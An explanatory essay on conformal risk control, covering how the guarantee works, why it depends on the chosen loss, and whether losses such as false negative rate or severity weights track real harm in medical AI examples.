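# Choosing the loss in conformal risk control, and whether it tracks real-world harm

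## What a risk-control guarantee promises and where the loss enters

Conformal risk control (CRC) is a statistical procedure for tuning an AI system so that its expected error on a new case stays at or below a limit the user picks in advance. It works on a finished model without needing access to its internals, and it assumes nothing about the shape of the data's distribution. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) presented it as a generalisation of conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s.

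"Error" here means a number called the loss, which the user chooses. The guarantee holds whether the loss tracks injuries to patients or something unimportant, so it can be correct without showing how much harm the system does. Researchers have chosen the loss in quite different ways.

### The parts of the procedure

Suppose a hospital has a model that reads doctors' letters and lists the medicines each patient takes. The model gives every medicine in its dictionary a score between 0 and 1, which is higher when the letter seems to mention that medicine as current. Conformal risk control (CRC) is a way to decide how high a score must be before a medicine goes on the list.

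The cut-off is 1 − λ, where λ is the control parameter, so the system lists every medicine with a score of at least 1 − λ. At λ = 0 the list holds only medicines with a perfect score. The list grows as λ rises, and at λ = 1 it holds the whole dictionary. A larger λ is more cautious in the sense that the list misses fewer of the patient's real medicines.

To choose λ, the hospital takes n letters that the model never saw in training and asks a pharmacist to write the true list of medicines for each. These letters and lists are the calibration set. The loss for a letter is the fraction of the pharmacist's medicines that are missing from the system's list. If the system finds four of five medicines, the loss is 0.2. The average of this loss is the false negative rate (FNR). The risk is the expected loss on a new letter, and the target, α, is the limit the hospital sets on the risk, say 0.10.

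The loss has to meet some conditions. It needs a known maximum, B, which is 1 for a fraction. It must be monotone, meaning that it never rises when λ rises (for losses that break this condition there are other tools, such as the multiple-testing method of Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*). And at the most cautious setting it must fall to α or below, so that a safe choice always exists. The CRC rule is then to choose the smallest λ for which

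n/(n+1) × (mean calibration loss at λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α

and to use the most cautious setting if no λ passes.

Take n = 99, B = 1 and α = 0.10. Multiplying through by 100 gives (sum of the calibration losses) + 1 ≤ 10, so the 99 losses may sum to at most 9. Tuning their average to 0.10 would have allowed 9.9. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes the rule in terms of a budget of (n+1)α, which here is 10 units. One unit is reserved for the new letter's unseen loss, which leaves nine for the calibration letters. The paper also shows that CRC leaves part of this budget unused and that a refined procedure can use it.

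The reserve matters less as the calibration set grows. With 1,000 cases, the mean calibration loss can be as high as 0.0991, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) calculate in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. With nine cases, it must be exactly zero. With eight, the reserve alone (one ninth) exceeds the target, so the rule falls back on λ = 1 regardless of the data. The guarantee would still be valid, but the hospital's list would contain every medicine in the dictionary.

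The guarantee holds up well on real data. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 calibration images to tune a model that marks gut polyps in medical images. The loss was the fraction of polyp pixels missed, and the target was 0.10. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average risk on the remaining 781 images was 0.0987.

### Why exchangeability is enough

CRC's one assumption about the data is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration letters and the new letter into any order would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single population satisfy this. Given a heap of 99 calibration letters and one new letter, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 100.

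Someone who could see all 100 losses could find λ*, the smallest λ at which their average is at most 0.10. Because λ* depends on which letters are in the heap and not on their order, the new letter's expected loss at λ* is the average over the heap, which is at most 0.10.

Nobody can compute λ* because the new letter has no pharmacist's list, so the CRC rule substitutes the worst possible value, B, for the missing loss. Any λ that passes with the worst value also passes with the true one, so the selected λ is at least as cautious as λ*. Since the loss never rises with caution, the new letter's loss at the selected λ is no bigger than its loss at λ*, and its expected value is also at most 0.10. This completes the proof, apart from a technical condition on continuity.

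Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that the method isn't much more cautious than it needs to be. If the cases are independent and the losses don't jump at predictable places, the risk is at least α − 2B/(n+1). In the example with 99 letters, the risk lies between 0.08 and 0.10.

The assumption fails if the hospital changes its letter template after calibration or starts treating a different sort of patient, because the new letter is no longer exchangeable with the calibration letters. The expected loss can then exceed α, by at most B times the sum of the distances between each calibration case's distribution and the new case's. These distances are measured in total variation, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, point out that for a related method the training data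 may come from a different distribution, as long as the calibration data and the new cases come from the same distribution as each other. The argument above doesn't use the training data either.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) restates the proof in two steps. First, a monotone loss makes the choice of λ stable when one case is removed from the data. Second, this stability is enough to control the risk. The proof uses boundedness, monotonicity and exchangeability, but it doesn't depend on what the loss means.

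### Ordinary conformal prediction as a special case

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers and limits the probability that the true answer is missing from it. For a photograph of a squirrel, the set might be {fox squirrel, marten}. Conformal risk control reduces to this method when the loss is 1 if the true answer is missing from the set and 0 otherwise. The expected value of that loss is the probability of a miss, so limiting the expected loss limits that probability.

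The procedures also match. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.10, CRC allows a total loss of 9, which here means nine cases whose true answer falls outside the set. Conformal prediction usually gives each case a score that is higher when the model fits the true answer badly, and sets the cut-off at the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. That leaves nine cases above the cut-off, the same number that CRC allows.

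CRC also allows losses that count errors by degree. If a list omits one medicine out of twenty, the all-or-nothing loss is 1, the same as for an empty list, while the false negative rate is 0.05. Which loss better reflects the actual harm depends on the medicine omitted and can't be determined from the mathematics of CRC alone.

### Expectation and high probability

The guarantee is about an average over both the new case and the draw of the calibration set, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states in the theorem. But a hospital draws only one calibration set, fixes λ from it, and keeps using that λ. A different set of 99 letters would have given a different λ, perhaps a stricter one.

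For conformal prediction, the size of this effect is known exactly. For one fixed calibration set, the share of new cases whose set contains the true answer follows a Beta distribution. Angelopoulos and Bates use this distribution to advise on sample sizes, noting that with 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.10, the share typically falls between 88% and 92%. In the 99-case example, the same formula gives a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The long-run miss rate exceeds the 10% target in roughly 46% of calibration draws, but the guarantee still holds because lower miss rates in the other draws keep the average within the target.

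Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, measured how often CRC exceeds its target risk. They used it to control the false negative rate when listing the objects in photographs from MS-COCO, a standard image collection. Across 10,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration images, CRC exceeded the target in 43.76%. In a synthetic test with only ten calibration cases and a target of 0.4, it exceeded the target in 20.92% of trials, although the mean risk was 0.336. They quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who said that an astronaut bound for Mars would rather know about their own spacecraft than about the average life of an imaginary population of similar ones.

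The alternative is a guarantee that holds with high probability. Bates and colleagues define it with a second number, δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the risk of the chosen setting is at most α. They suggest 10% as a representative δ. Their simplest version requires the mean calibration loss to stay below α − √(log(1/δ)/2n). With α and δ both at 0.10, this threshold is about 0.066 for 1,000 cases, compared with CRC's 0.0991. For 99 cases it is below zero, so no setting could pass. Bates and colleagues give this formula only as an illustration and recommend much tighter ones, but the safety margin still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while CRC's shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n.

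The high-probability method produces longer outputs. In the MS-COCO test it never exceeded the target, but its lists averaged 3.57 objects, compared with 2.93 for CRC. Snell and Griffiths propose a Bayesian method that falls between the two, averaging 3.04 objects with a failure rate of 5.11% against a goal of 5%.

A company that calibrates hundreds of separate systems might reasonably be content with a guarantee in expectation, since its good and bad calibration draws will tend to even out. A hospital with one system has a stronger reason to want the high-probability version. *Three versions of risk-controlling prediction sets* (2023) observes that choosing a loss and deciding how to treat the calibration set's randomness are separate decisions, which users can combine as they like. Neither type of guarantee makes a badly chosen loss sensible.

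Both kinds of guarantee are also marginal, meaning that they average over cases. In an extreme example from Angelopoulos and Bates, group A makes up 90% of the population and group B 10%, and the prediction sets contain the right answer for everyone in group A and nobody in group B. Overall coverage is still the specified 90%. Similarly, within any group, many small losses and a few enormous ones can produce the same mean loss. Conditional value-at-risk (the average over the worst few per cent of cases) is one summary that would differ between the two.

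In *Conformal Tradeoffs*, Zwart (2026) studies yes-or-no classifiers with a fixed, calibrated rule and finds that systems with the same coverage can differ widely in how often they commit to a single answer, how often they defer, and how often a committed answer is wrong. Because coverage doesn't determine these rates, Zwart recommends measuring them directly on a separate audit sample.

### Two places for a stand-in

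Perfect knowledge is hard to obtain, so practitioners often substitute something easier to get. In CRC, the substitute can serve as the score or as the loss label, and the consequences are very different.

The score is the number that ranks or filters outputs when the system is running. In the hospital example, it is the model's number for each medicine. It is always a stand-in for the true list, which nobody knows at that moment. The guarantee holds even when the score is poor. Angelopoulos and Bates consider scores that are random noise. Calibration then sets the cut-off so that the sets are large enough to contain the truth at the required rate by chance. With ten possible answers and a 10% target, each answer is included with a probability of about 0.9, and the typical set contains nine of the ten. Such sets are valid but nearly useless, and their size makes the problem with the score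 easy to see.

The loss label is the judgement from which the loss is computed, in this case the pharmacist's list. Suppose the hospital saves money by having a second AI model write the calibration lists. The proof still holds, since it doesn't depend on a pharmacist having written them, but the guarantee now applies to the loss that the second model would have recorded on the new letter. If the second model's lists leave out a tenth of every patient's medicines, and the tuned system also misses all of those, the system can meet its 10% target on the recorded medicines while missing 19% of the real ones (a tenth of the recorded nine-tenths, plus all of the unrecorded tenth). The hospital can't detect this from the tuned system's output lists, which even get shorter.

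Replacing the score changes which λ the rule selects and how useful the output is, but it doesn't change the quantity being controlled, as replacing the loss label does. A language model that grades outputs can supply either the score or the loss label, and describing a system as "calibrated with an AI judge" leaves unclear which one it supplies.

Labels can also err in the other direction, including those written by people. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied CRC to a question-answering system, with a loss based on how many words the best candidate answer shares with a reference answer. When asked who told the story of the prodigal son, the system gave "jesus" as one candidate, while the reference was "Jesus Christ". The overlap score is 0.66, so a correct answer has a loss of about a third. The paper acknowledges such mismatches and treats them as "part of the randomness in the task", which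 is reasonable for a demonstration. Angelopoulos and colleagues chose the target of 0.3 by checking by hand which level reliably gave approximately correct answers. The average risk over 1,000 splits was 0.2996, very close to the target, but only the check by hand connects that word-overlap figure to correct answers.

### From controlled loss to harm

How much does a limit on the loss say about harm? Let H be the harm that results from a case, in whatever unit the user finds meaningful, and L the loss (at least zero) on the same case. Suppose there is a constant c such that H is at most c × L whenever L is positive. If the loss is zero, this supposition gives no limit, and the harm is whatever it is. Putting the two situations together,

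H ≤ c × L + (H if L = 0, otherwise nothing).

Take expected values on both sides, and use the CRC guarantee that the expected loss is at most α:

expected harm ≤ cα + expected harm from cases with zero loss,

where the last part counts every other case as zero. CRC controls cα. It does nothing about harm in cases where the loss is zero.

In the hospital, a list with zero loss can still cause harm. It may contain every medicine the patient takes but also one the patient stopped last year, which a nurse then administers. Or it may give the right medicine with the wrong dose. Raising λ can make the first error more likely, because longer lists contain more medicines the patient doesn't take. A hospital that lowers α after an accident may therefore reduce cα but increase the harm that the loss doesn't measure.

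The constant c has to cover the worst case. If one missing medicine out of twenty can do 100 units of harm, the loss is 0.05 and c must be at least 2,000. With α = 0.10, the limit on harm is then at least 200 units per letter, which is too high to be useful. The calibration set contains only losses, so finding c would also require measuring harms separately.

Two systems can have the same controlled loss but do very different amounts of harm. In a hypothetical example, two systems each miss 10% of items, and every miss has a loss of 1. A mild miss does 1 unit of harm, a severe miss does 100, and an item the system finds does none. In the first system, 1% of the misses are severe, so the mean harm per item is 0.10 × (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100) = 0.199. In the second, half of the misses are severe, so the mean harm is 0.10 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100) = 5.05, about 25 times as much.

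It is reasonable for the loss for one mistake to be 100 times the loss for another. In a stylised example about brain scans, Bates and colleagues set the loss at 100 for missing a stroke and 0.1 for the least serious mistake, a ratio of 1,000.

The inequality holds for both systems. Here c is 100, so the limit is 100 × 0.10 = 10 units per item, which would be the actual harm if every miss were severe. To lower the limit to 1 unit, a user would have to set α to 0.01, and with 99 calibration cases the rule then permits no calibration loss. The first system's harm was already below 1 unit, at 0.199, but a user who had recorded only hits and misses could not have known that.

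## The view that users may supply any suitable loss

Angelopoulos, Bates, Fisch, Lei and Schuster, who invented conformal risk control, left the choice of loss to the user. Their method controls "any monotone loss function". Their paper is about statistics, and they don't defend this arrangement at length, but there is a good defence of it.

### The case for an open choice

Since the proof doesn't depend on what the loss means, the same few lines of code can tune a polyp detector or a question-answering system, and researchers who find a better measure of error can use it without waiting for a new theorem. Ordinary conformal prediction offered only the all-or-nothing loss. Bates and colleagues found that, on photographs with many objects, a conformal baseline that counted a list as wrong unless it held every object gave longer lists than a method that limited the fraction missed.

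Users can also write several losses instead of combining everything they care about into one. They give each loss its own target, run the rule once for each, and keep the most cautious of the resulting settings. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this setting meets every target. The hospital with the medicine lists could cap the average fraction of missed medicines at 10% and the probability of missing a blood thinner at 1%.

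Many fields already have a loss they commonly use. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe their four example losses as "commonly used within their respective application domains". Specialists in medical imaging have long experience of scoring segmentations (the outlines a model draws around organs or tumours), and a statistician's new score would probably be worse than theirs.

The best argument for this view may be openness. A doctor, a patient group or a regulator can read a written loss and object to it without following the proof, which a statistician can check without having a view on polyps. The usual practice of adjusting a threshold until the output looks right hides the value judgement in a number like 0.37. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in training AI agents. Users know what outcome they want, but the algorithms require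 settings such as a penalty weight, and users have to find the right setting by trial and error. With a loss and a target, they can state the outcome directly.

### What the four original losses count

Angelopoulos and colleagues ran four tests, including the polyp and question-answering ones, each over 1,000 random splits of the data. The models they used are now old, but the mean risk was just below the target in all four.

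| Task | Loss | Calibration cases | Target | Mean risk (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking gut polyps | Fraction of polyp pixels missed | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.0987 (0.0114) |
| Listing objects in photographs | Fraction of objects missed | 4,000 | 0.10 | 0.0996 (0.0052) |
| Classifying photographs | Distance in a tree of classes | 30,000 | 0.05 | 0.0499 (0.0011) |
| Answering questions | 1 minus the best word overlap | 2,500 | 0.30 | 0.2996 (0.0150) |

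The polyp loss gives every missed pixel in an image the same weight. It does not depend on which polyp a missed pixel belongs to, or on healthy tissue that the system marks by mistake.

The loss for listing objects works the same way, with objects in place of pixels. If the system misses a pedestrian, the loss is 1 when nothing else is in the photograph and 0.1 when there are nine other objects and the system finds them all, though the miss is hardly less harmful in the second case.

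The third task uses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose classes form a tree, with a breed of dog below "dog" and "dog" below "animal". When the system is unsure, it can answer with a broader category. The loss is zero if that category contains the true class. Otherwise, it is the number of steps from the answer to the nearest category that contains the true class, divided by the tree's depth of 14. Confusing two neighbouring classes gives a loss of 1/14, or about 0.07, whether they are two breeds of terrier or an edible and a poisonous mushroom.

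The word-overlap measure for question answering is the F1 score, which combines the share of the candidate's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference's words that appear in the candidate. It ignores word order and treats "not" like any other word. Suppose the reference is "take with food" and the candidate is "do not take with food". Three of the candidate's five words match, as do all three of the reference's, so F1 is 0.75 and the loss is 0.25, which is within the target of 0.30. Only the best candidate counts, so listing forty wrong answers beside a right one does not increase the loss.

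None of the four losses penalizes surplus output, whether that is healthy tissue, absent objects, a uselessly broad category or a wrong answer. The theorem requires a loss that never rises with caution. In these systems more caution means more output, so a loss that penalized the surplus would sometimes rise. For such systems, "any monotone loss" therefore means any loss that does not penalize false alarms.

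### Two polyps in one image

Suppose an image shows two polyps, one covering 900 pixels and the other 100. If the system finds all of the large one and none of the small one, it misses 100 of the 1,000 pixels, so the loss is 0.1, which is the target in the polyp test. The loss would be the same if it missed a tenth of each polyp along the edge. A doctor might barely notice the missing edges, but missing the small polyp could mean that nobody removes it. With 1,000 calibration images like this one, a system could miss the small polyp in 99% of them and still pass if it found every polyp pixel in the rest, because its mean loss would be 0.099 and the limit is 0.0991.

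Bates and colleagues had dealt with this problem in 2021, using the same polyp collections and the same model. They calculated the fraction of pixels missed for each polyp separately and then averaged over the polyps in the image, so that missing a small one entirely would still produce a large loss. In the example, the two fractions are 0 and 1, so the loss is 0.5. The loss for the shaved edges is still 0.1. Supporters of an open choice can fairly claim this as a success, since the researchers saw that a loss didn't fit their purpose and replaced it without changing the statistical method. But the per-polyp loss doesn't fully solve the problem, because at a target of 0.10 a system can still miss the small polyp in about one such image in five.

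The same thing happens with real data. Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026), in *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, trained a network to predict where a model's outline of a lesion is wrong, so that a human reviewer knows where to look. They used CRC to decide how many pixels to flag. With a loss that pooled all the wrong pixels in an image, the system met its overall target. But most wrong pixels lie along the outline, where a reviewer would look anyway. Away from the outline, the system failed to flag an average of 31.8% of the wrong pixels in skin images and 36.4% in breast ultrasound, and these errors include whole missed regions. Calibrating the two zones separately reduced these figures to 19.3% and 20.9%, while increasing the average flagged area by 1.6 and 4.9 percentage points.

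Established error measures may also have been designed for a different purpose. Researchers often compare tumour segmentations by Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline. *Lesion Overlap Ranks PET Segmentation Models* (2026) points out that doctors who sort cancer patients by risk use total tumour volume instead. It also notes that Dice depends on the sum of the missed and wrongly added volumes, while the error in total volume depends on their difference. If a patient has 100 ml of tumour, a model that misses 20 ml and wrongly adds 20 ml elsewhere has a Dice score of 0.80 but gets the total volume exactly right. A model that misses 20 ml and adds nothing has a higher Dice score, 0.89, but its total is 20% too low.

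*Spatial Atlas-Informed Loss Ensembles for Whole-Body PSMA PET/CT Metastasis Segmentation* (2026) adds that Dice can improve because the model finds a lesion it used to miss or because it fills in one it had already found. Those improvements may mean very different things to the patient. Medical imaging seems to have good measures for ranking models, but they may be poor measures to guarantee.

### What the mathematics rules out

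Even a user with a clear idea of the harm can't always write it into the loss. CRC needs a maximum loss, B, and some harms have no obvious maximum, such as the number of people who catch a disease from one undiagnosed patient. The user then has to impose a cap, and a higher cap requires more calibration data. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) notes that the calibration set must have at least B/α − 1 cases before CRC can do better than its most cautious setting. With a target (α) of 0.10, a loss capped at 100 needs 999 cases, compared with nine for a loss capped at 1. CRC also allows for a loss of B on the new case at every setting, although, as *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* observes, the largest possible loss may be much lower at cautious settings.

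The need for a safe setting can be just as much of a problem. Paul and colleagues cite a study of tumour scans in which the method, using a single threshold, could certify a limit on the tumour volume missed but not on how often the system missed a lesion altogether. Lowering the threshold doesn't recover a lesion for which the network found no evidence. For a patient with a small tumour, missing the lesion altogether is probably a more important loss than the volume missed.

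Monotonicity excludes more losses than any other condition. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that without it, the expected loss can be arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. Their counterexample is a system with many equally bad settings and one safe setting at the end. CRC selects the least cautious setting with good calibration results, and with enough settings, one of the bad ones will produce good calibration results by chance.

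With nine calibration cases and a target of 0.10, a setting passes only if all nine losses are zero. Suppose there are 1,000 bad settings, each of which produces a loss of 1 half the time, independently of the others. Any one of them has a 1/512 chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 86%. When one passes, the new case has an even chance of a loss of 1, so the expected loss is about 0.43, more than four times the target. A monotone loss prevents this kind of luck because its values at different settings can't vary independently.

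With 99 calibration cases, the problem nearly disappears. A bad setting would pass only if at most nine of its 99 losses were 1. Since each loss has an even chance of being 1, the probability of that is below one in 10^17. The counterexample rules out a general theorem, but it matters less for a user with plenty of data and a modest number of settings.

### Ways round monotonicity

The most useful loss that CRC excluded is probably the error rate among answered cases. Many systems answer only when confident and pass the rest to a person, and users care about how often the answers they receive are wrong. Suppose a system answers ten questions and gets two wrong, an error rate of 20%. Raising the confidence threshold makes it withhold one answer. If that answer was wrong, the error rate falls to 11%, but if it was right, the rate rises to 22%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question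 Answering* (2026) shows the same effect algebraically, with a loss that rises by α when the system drops a correct answer and falls by 1 − α when it drops a wrong one.

Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a simple repair, which is to monotonise the loss. For each case, the user replaces the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. The new loss can't rise as the setting becomes more cautious, and it is never below the original, so CRC controls both. But averaging these worst losses can overstate the original average. If one case has a loss of 1 only at λ = 0.6 and another only at λ = 0.8, their average is never above 0.5, but after monotonising it is 1 everywhere up to 0.6. The user can monotonise the average curve instead, which adds much less unnecessary caution, but Angelopoulos and colleagues could prove control for this version only in the limit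 of a very large calibration set.

In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos and colleagues do not require monotonicity. The user lists candidate settings, say 1,000 thresholds, and tests for each one the hypothesis that its risk is above α. Each test gives a p-value, which bounds the probability of seeing calibration losses this low if the hypothesis were true. A setting passes if its p-value is small enough. Among 1,000 tests, some unsafe settings may pass by chance, so the cutoff must be stricter than for a single test. The crudest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the allowed failure probability δ by the number of tests. With δ = 0.10, each p-value must then be at most 0.0001.

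The fixed-sequence version is usually less severe. The user orders the settings before looking at the calibration data, normally with the most promising first, then tests each at the full 0.10 level and stops at the first failure. The procedure can approve an unsafe setting only if it approves the earliest unsafe one in the sequence, so the probability of approving any unsafe setting is at most 0.10. The user can then choose freely among the approved settings.

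Angelopoulos and colleagues say that these techniques apply to "any notion of statistical error". They used them to limit the error rate among answered cases on ImageNet, and to limit three errors at once in object detection (missed objects, inaccurate outlines and wrong names). However, the guarantee is a high-probability one, which generally makes the system more cautious, and sometimes no setting passes.

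Two results from 2026 recover a guarantee in expectation. Angelopoulos keeps the part of the CRC proof that derives risk control from stability and looks for sources of stability other than monotonicity. The number β limits how much the loss on a case rises, on average, when the setting is chosen from the other n cases instead of all n + 1. If the setting chosen from all n + 1 cases has a risk of at most α − β, the setting chosen without the new case has a risk of at most α.

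The user estimates β by resampling the calibration set and lowers the target by that amount. For error among answered cases on ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration cases and a 10% limit, Angelopoulos estimated β at 0.006. The correction raised accuracy from just under 90% to slightly over. For the share of marked pixels that aren't polyp, the estimate was 0.00007, small enough to disregard. Nobody has yet proved that the resampling estimate is reliable here, which Angelopoulos lists as future work, so the corrected targets rest partly on experiment.

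Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, need no such estimate. They prove that if the user chooses from m settings and the cases are independent draws from one population, the risk of ordinary CRC exceeds α by at most an amount of order √(log m / n). The exact bound is

B√(log(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2√(2n log(2m))).

For 100 settings and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.056 with 1,000 calibration cases and 0.018 with 10,000. Doubling the number of settings raises the 1,000-case bound only to 0.061. To guarantee a risk of 0.10 with 1,000 cases, the user would aim for about 0.044. With 99 cases the bound is 0.18, which is too large for a 10% guarantee. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that the CRC rule can't do better than this rate in general. A monotone loss needs a much smaller reserve, about 0.001 with 1,000 cases.

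One experiment applied the method to photographs from MS-COCO, with a loss that combines missed objects with a penalty for long lists. Under the corrected rule, the risk exceeded the target of 0.33 in about 1% of 3,000 random splits, and the lists averaged 8.7 objects. Making each loss monotone controlled the risk about as well (2%), but the lists averaged 12.6 objects. The experiment doesn't quite confirm the theorem, because the guarantee requires the risk at the last setting to be below the corrected target of about 0.29, and the estimated risk there was 0.32.

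Prinster and colleagues applied a third method to answers to medical questions. Their loss was the share of false claims among those the system kept, and they searched from the safest threshold towards riskier ones, stopping before the average loss exceeded the limit. The share of false claims stayed at or below every target they tried, and the system kept at least as many true claims as with *Learn then Test* or monotonised losses, often many more. Their theorem assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the threshold, but the share of false claims jumps whenever the system drops a claim, so the experiment is better evidence than the theorem for this loss.

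These methods let users limit many more kinds of harm, including wrong answers among those a model gives, false claims in medical advice, and healthy tissue among the pixels marked as diseased. Angelopoulos also uses stability to remove average bias from predictions of reoffending across overlapping racial groups and sexes. The hospital could limit the share of listed medicines that the patient no longer takes, a harm that its original loss left out.

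The hospital would find it harder to combine both kinds of error. Suppose its loss averages the share of true medicines missed and the share of listed medicines that are wrong. An empty list has a loss of 0.5, because it misses everything. A list of the whole dictionary also has a loss of nearly 0.5, because almost everything on it is wrong. Neither extreme setting is close to a target of 0.10, so the hospital has no safe setting from which to start the bound of Aldirawi and colleagues. It could add one, such as sending the letter to a pharmacist, or it could use *Learn then Test* and accept that perhaps no setting will pass.

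### Whether convenience decides

Users may supply any suitable loss, but the research literature suggests that they often use whichever one is already in the code. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction* calls the false negative rate a common choice for segmentation and bases its loss on it. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), which trains a model with the later calibration in mind, uses the same loss as the original tests, the fraction of tumour missed, and the same polyp model, PraNet. It reduced false positives by 23–42% on average while holding the missed fraction at its target, an improvement on a harm that the controlled loss doesn't include. *Conformal Lesion Segmentation for 3D Medical Images* (2025) goes further and calls the false negative rate a critical safety metric.

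The original authors did something similar. In 2021, Bates, Angelopoulos and Lei used a per-polyp loss and gave a clear reason for preferring it. When they and new co-authors used the same images to demonstrate conformal risk control, they switched to the plain fraction of polyp pixels missed, without explaining the change. To show that a loss can give some mistakes more weight than others, Bates and colleagues drew the weights for the ImageNet classes at random.

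Much of this is understandable, because these papers test statistical procedures, for which random weights work as well as carefully chosen ones, and because a familiar loss makes results easier to compare. A hospital buying a polyp detector has different concerns, but its engineers are likely to copy the examples in such papers, and the pixel loss comes with working code and no warning about small polyps.

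Letting users choose the loss works better when they start by identifying the harm. Paul and colleagues first asked which errors a reviewer would overlook, then split their loss accordingly. They used the standard calibration rule, which would have run just as easily on the pooled loss that left a third of those errors unflagged.

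## The view that errors should be weighted by severity

The false negative rate counts a missed vitamin tablet and missed insulin equally, although a patient who goes a week without the vitamin will probably be fine and one who goes a week without insulin may die. Supporters of severity weights therefore think that a limit on this rate is poor evidence of safety, even if the proof behind it is sound. Gu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation* that risk-control guarantees are "only as informative as the loss being controlled".

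Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* about AI systems that question patients to reach a diagnosis. Many of these systems choose the question that should reduce their uncertainty most, but that uncertainty can be the same whether the unresolved alternative is trivial or deadly. In the paper's example, further questions about acid reflux make the system more confident but leave open whether the patient has acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart.

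A hospital has to choose some weights, even if critics can call them arbitrary. Counting every miss as 1 is also a choice of weights, and it treats a missed vitamin as equal to a missed insulin dose. Rough weights of 1 and 100 are probably closer to the truth. Good weights also make the loss track harm more closely. For the two systems described earlier, which both missed 10% of items, a loss of 1 for a mild miss and 100 for a severe one would have equalled the harm exactly.

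### Severity as distance between drugs

Gu and colleagues' method, Conformal Severity Control, produces lists of recommended medicines. It takes its weights from the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) classification, a World Health Organization system that sorts medicines into a five-level tree. Metformin, for example, has the code A10BA02. A stands for the digestive tract and metabolism, A10 for diabetes drugs, A10B for those that lower blood glucose (other than insulins), A10BA for the biguanide chemical family, and the full code for metformin itself.

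The experiments use the first four levels. For each medicine a doctor prescribed, the method finds the closest medicine on the system's list and counts the levels they share. The severity is 1 minus a quarter of that number, so it is 0 for an exact match, 0.75 if the two share only the broadest level, and 1 if they share none. The loss for a patient is the average severity over all their prescribed medicines.

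Suppose a patient takes four medicines. The system lists two of them, a drug that shares three levels with the third, and nothing related to the fourth. The loss is (0 + 0 + 0.25 + 1)/4, or about 0.31, while the false negative rate is 0.5.

This loss satisfies CRC's conditions. It lies between 0 and 1, adding a medicine to the list cannot move the closest match further away, and a list of every medicine has a loss of zero. Gu and colleagues can therefore use the standard rule, which counts the new patient's loss as 1, the maximum. They try 401 evenly spaced values of λ and select the smallest that satisfies the rule.

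They tested the method on MIMIC-IV, a collection of records from a Boston hospital. A medical language model scored 300 common types of medicine for each patient's most recent admission, using the patient's diagnoses, procedures and earlier prescriptions. The calibration set had 3,826 patients.

| Target | Mean severity | Medicines listed | Prescribed medicines found | Mean severity of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
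| 0.125 | 0.1218 | 28.5 | 81.3% | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.2439 | 16.4 | 66.1% | 0.72 |
| 0.35 | 0.3465 | 11.7 | 55.1% | 0.77 |

The mean severity was just below the target each time. At a target of 0.25, the system found two-thirds of the prescribed medicines exactly, but its closest match to a missed one typically shared only the broadest level, as the last column (mean severity divided by the share of medicines missed) shows. Gu and colleagues describe this target as allowing an average severity comparable to a one-level mismatch, but that average combines exact matches with more severe misses. More than half of the medicines on the lists were ones that the doctors hadn't prescribed, which the loss doesn't count. Gu and colleagues also offer a version that controls the average over each patient's worst-matched medicines, but it needs much longer lists.

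Distance in the ATC tree is also a doubtful measure of harm. Diabetes drugs (A10), laxatives (A06) and mineral supplements (A12) all belong to group A. Missing a diabetes drug when the closest match is a laxative has a severity of 0.75, and so does missing a laxative when the closest match is a mineral supplement. The distance measures how different the substitute is, but the harm depends on what the patient has to go without. Insulin and a vitamin would each have a severity of 1 if the list had nothing related to them, so this loss doesn't capture the difference in harm that makes severity weights appealing.

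A near miss could still be useful if it reminds a doctor of the right drug. Gu and colleagues haven't tested this, and they acknowledge that the link between their measure and clinical harm needs further study. They list an evaluation with clinicians as future work.

### Why a new loss can return the same lists

For comparison, Gu and colleagues also used CRC to control the ordinary false negative rate. They chose its target to match either the average length of the severity method's lists or the share of medicines found. In all six settings they tried, CRC then picked the same cutoff as the severity method and returned identical lists.

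The model's scores put each patient's medicines in a fixed order, and the cutoff determines how far down the order the list goes. CRC uses the loss only to choose the cutoff, so two losses that lead to the same cutoff produce the same list for every patient. If the model scores a laxative above insulin, any list that includes insulin also includes the laxative, even if the loss for missing insulin is 100 times the loss for missing the laxative.

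Changing the loss changes the cutoff for a given target, and not always in the direction a user might expect. Each missed medicine adds 1 to the count of misses used to calculate the false negative rate, but at most 1 to the total severity. The severity loss therefore never exceeds the false negative rate, and at the same target its lists are usually shorter and never longer. With a target of 0.25, a system that controls the false negative rate has to find about 75% of prescribed medicines, while the severity version found 66%. A hospital that switched to this severity loss without lowering the target α would make its system less cautious.

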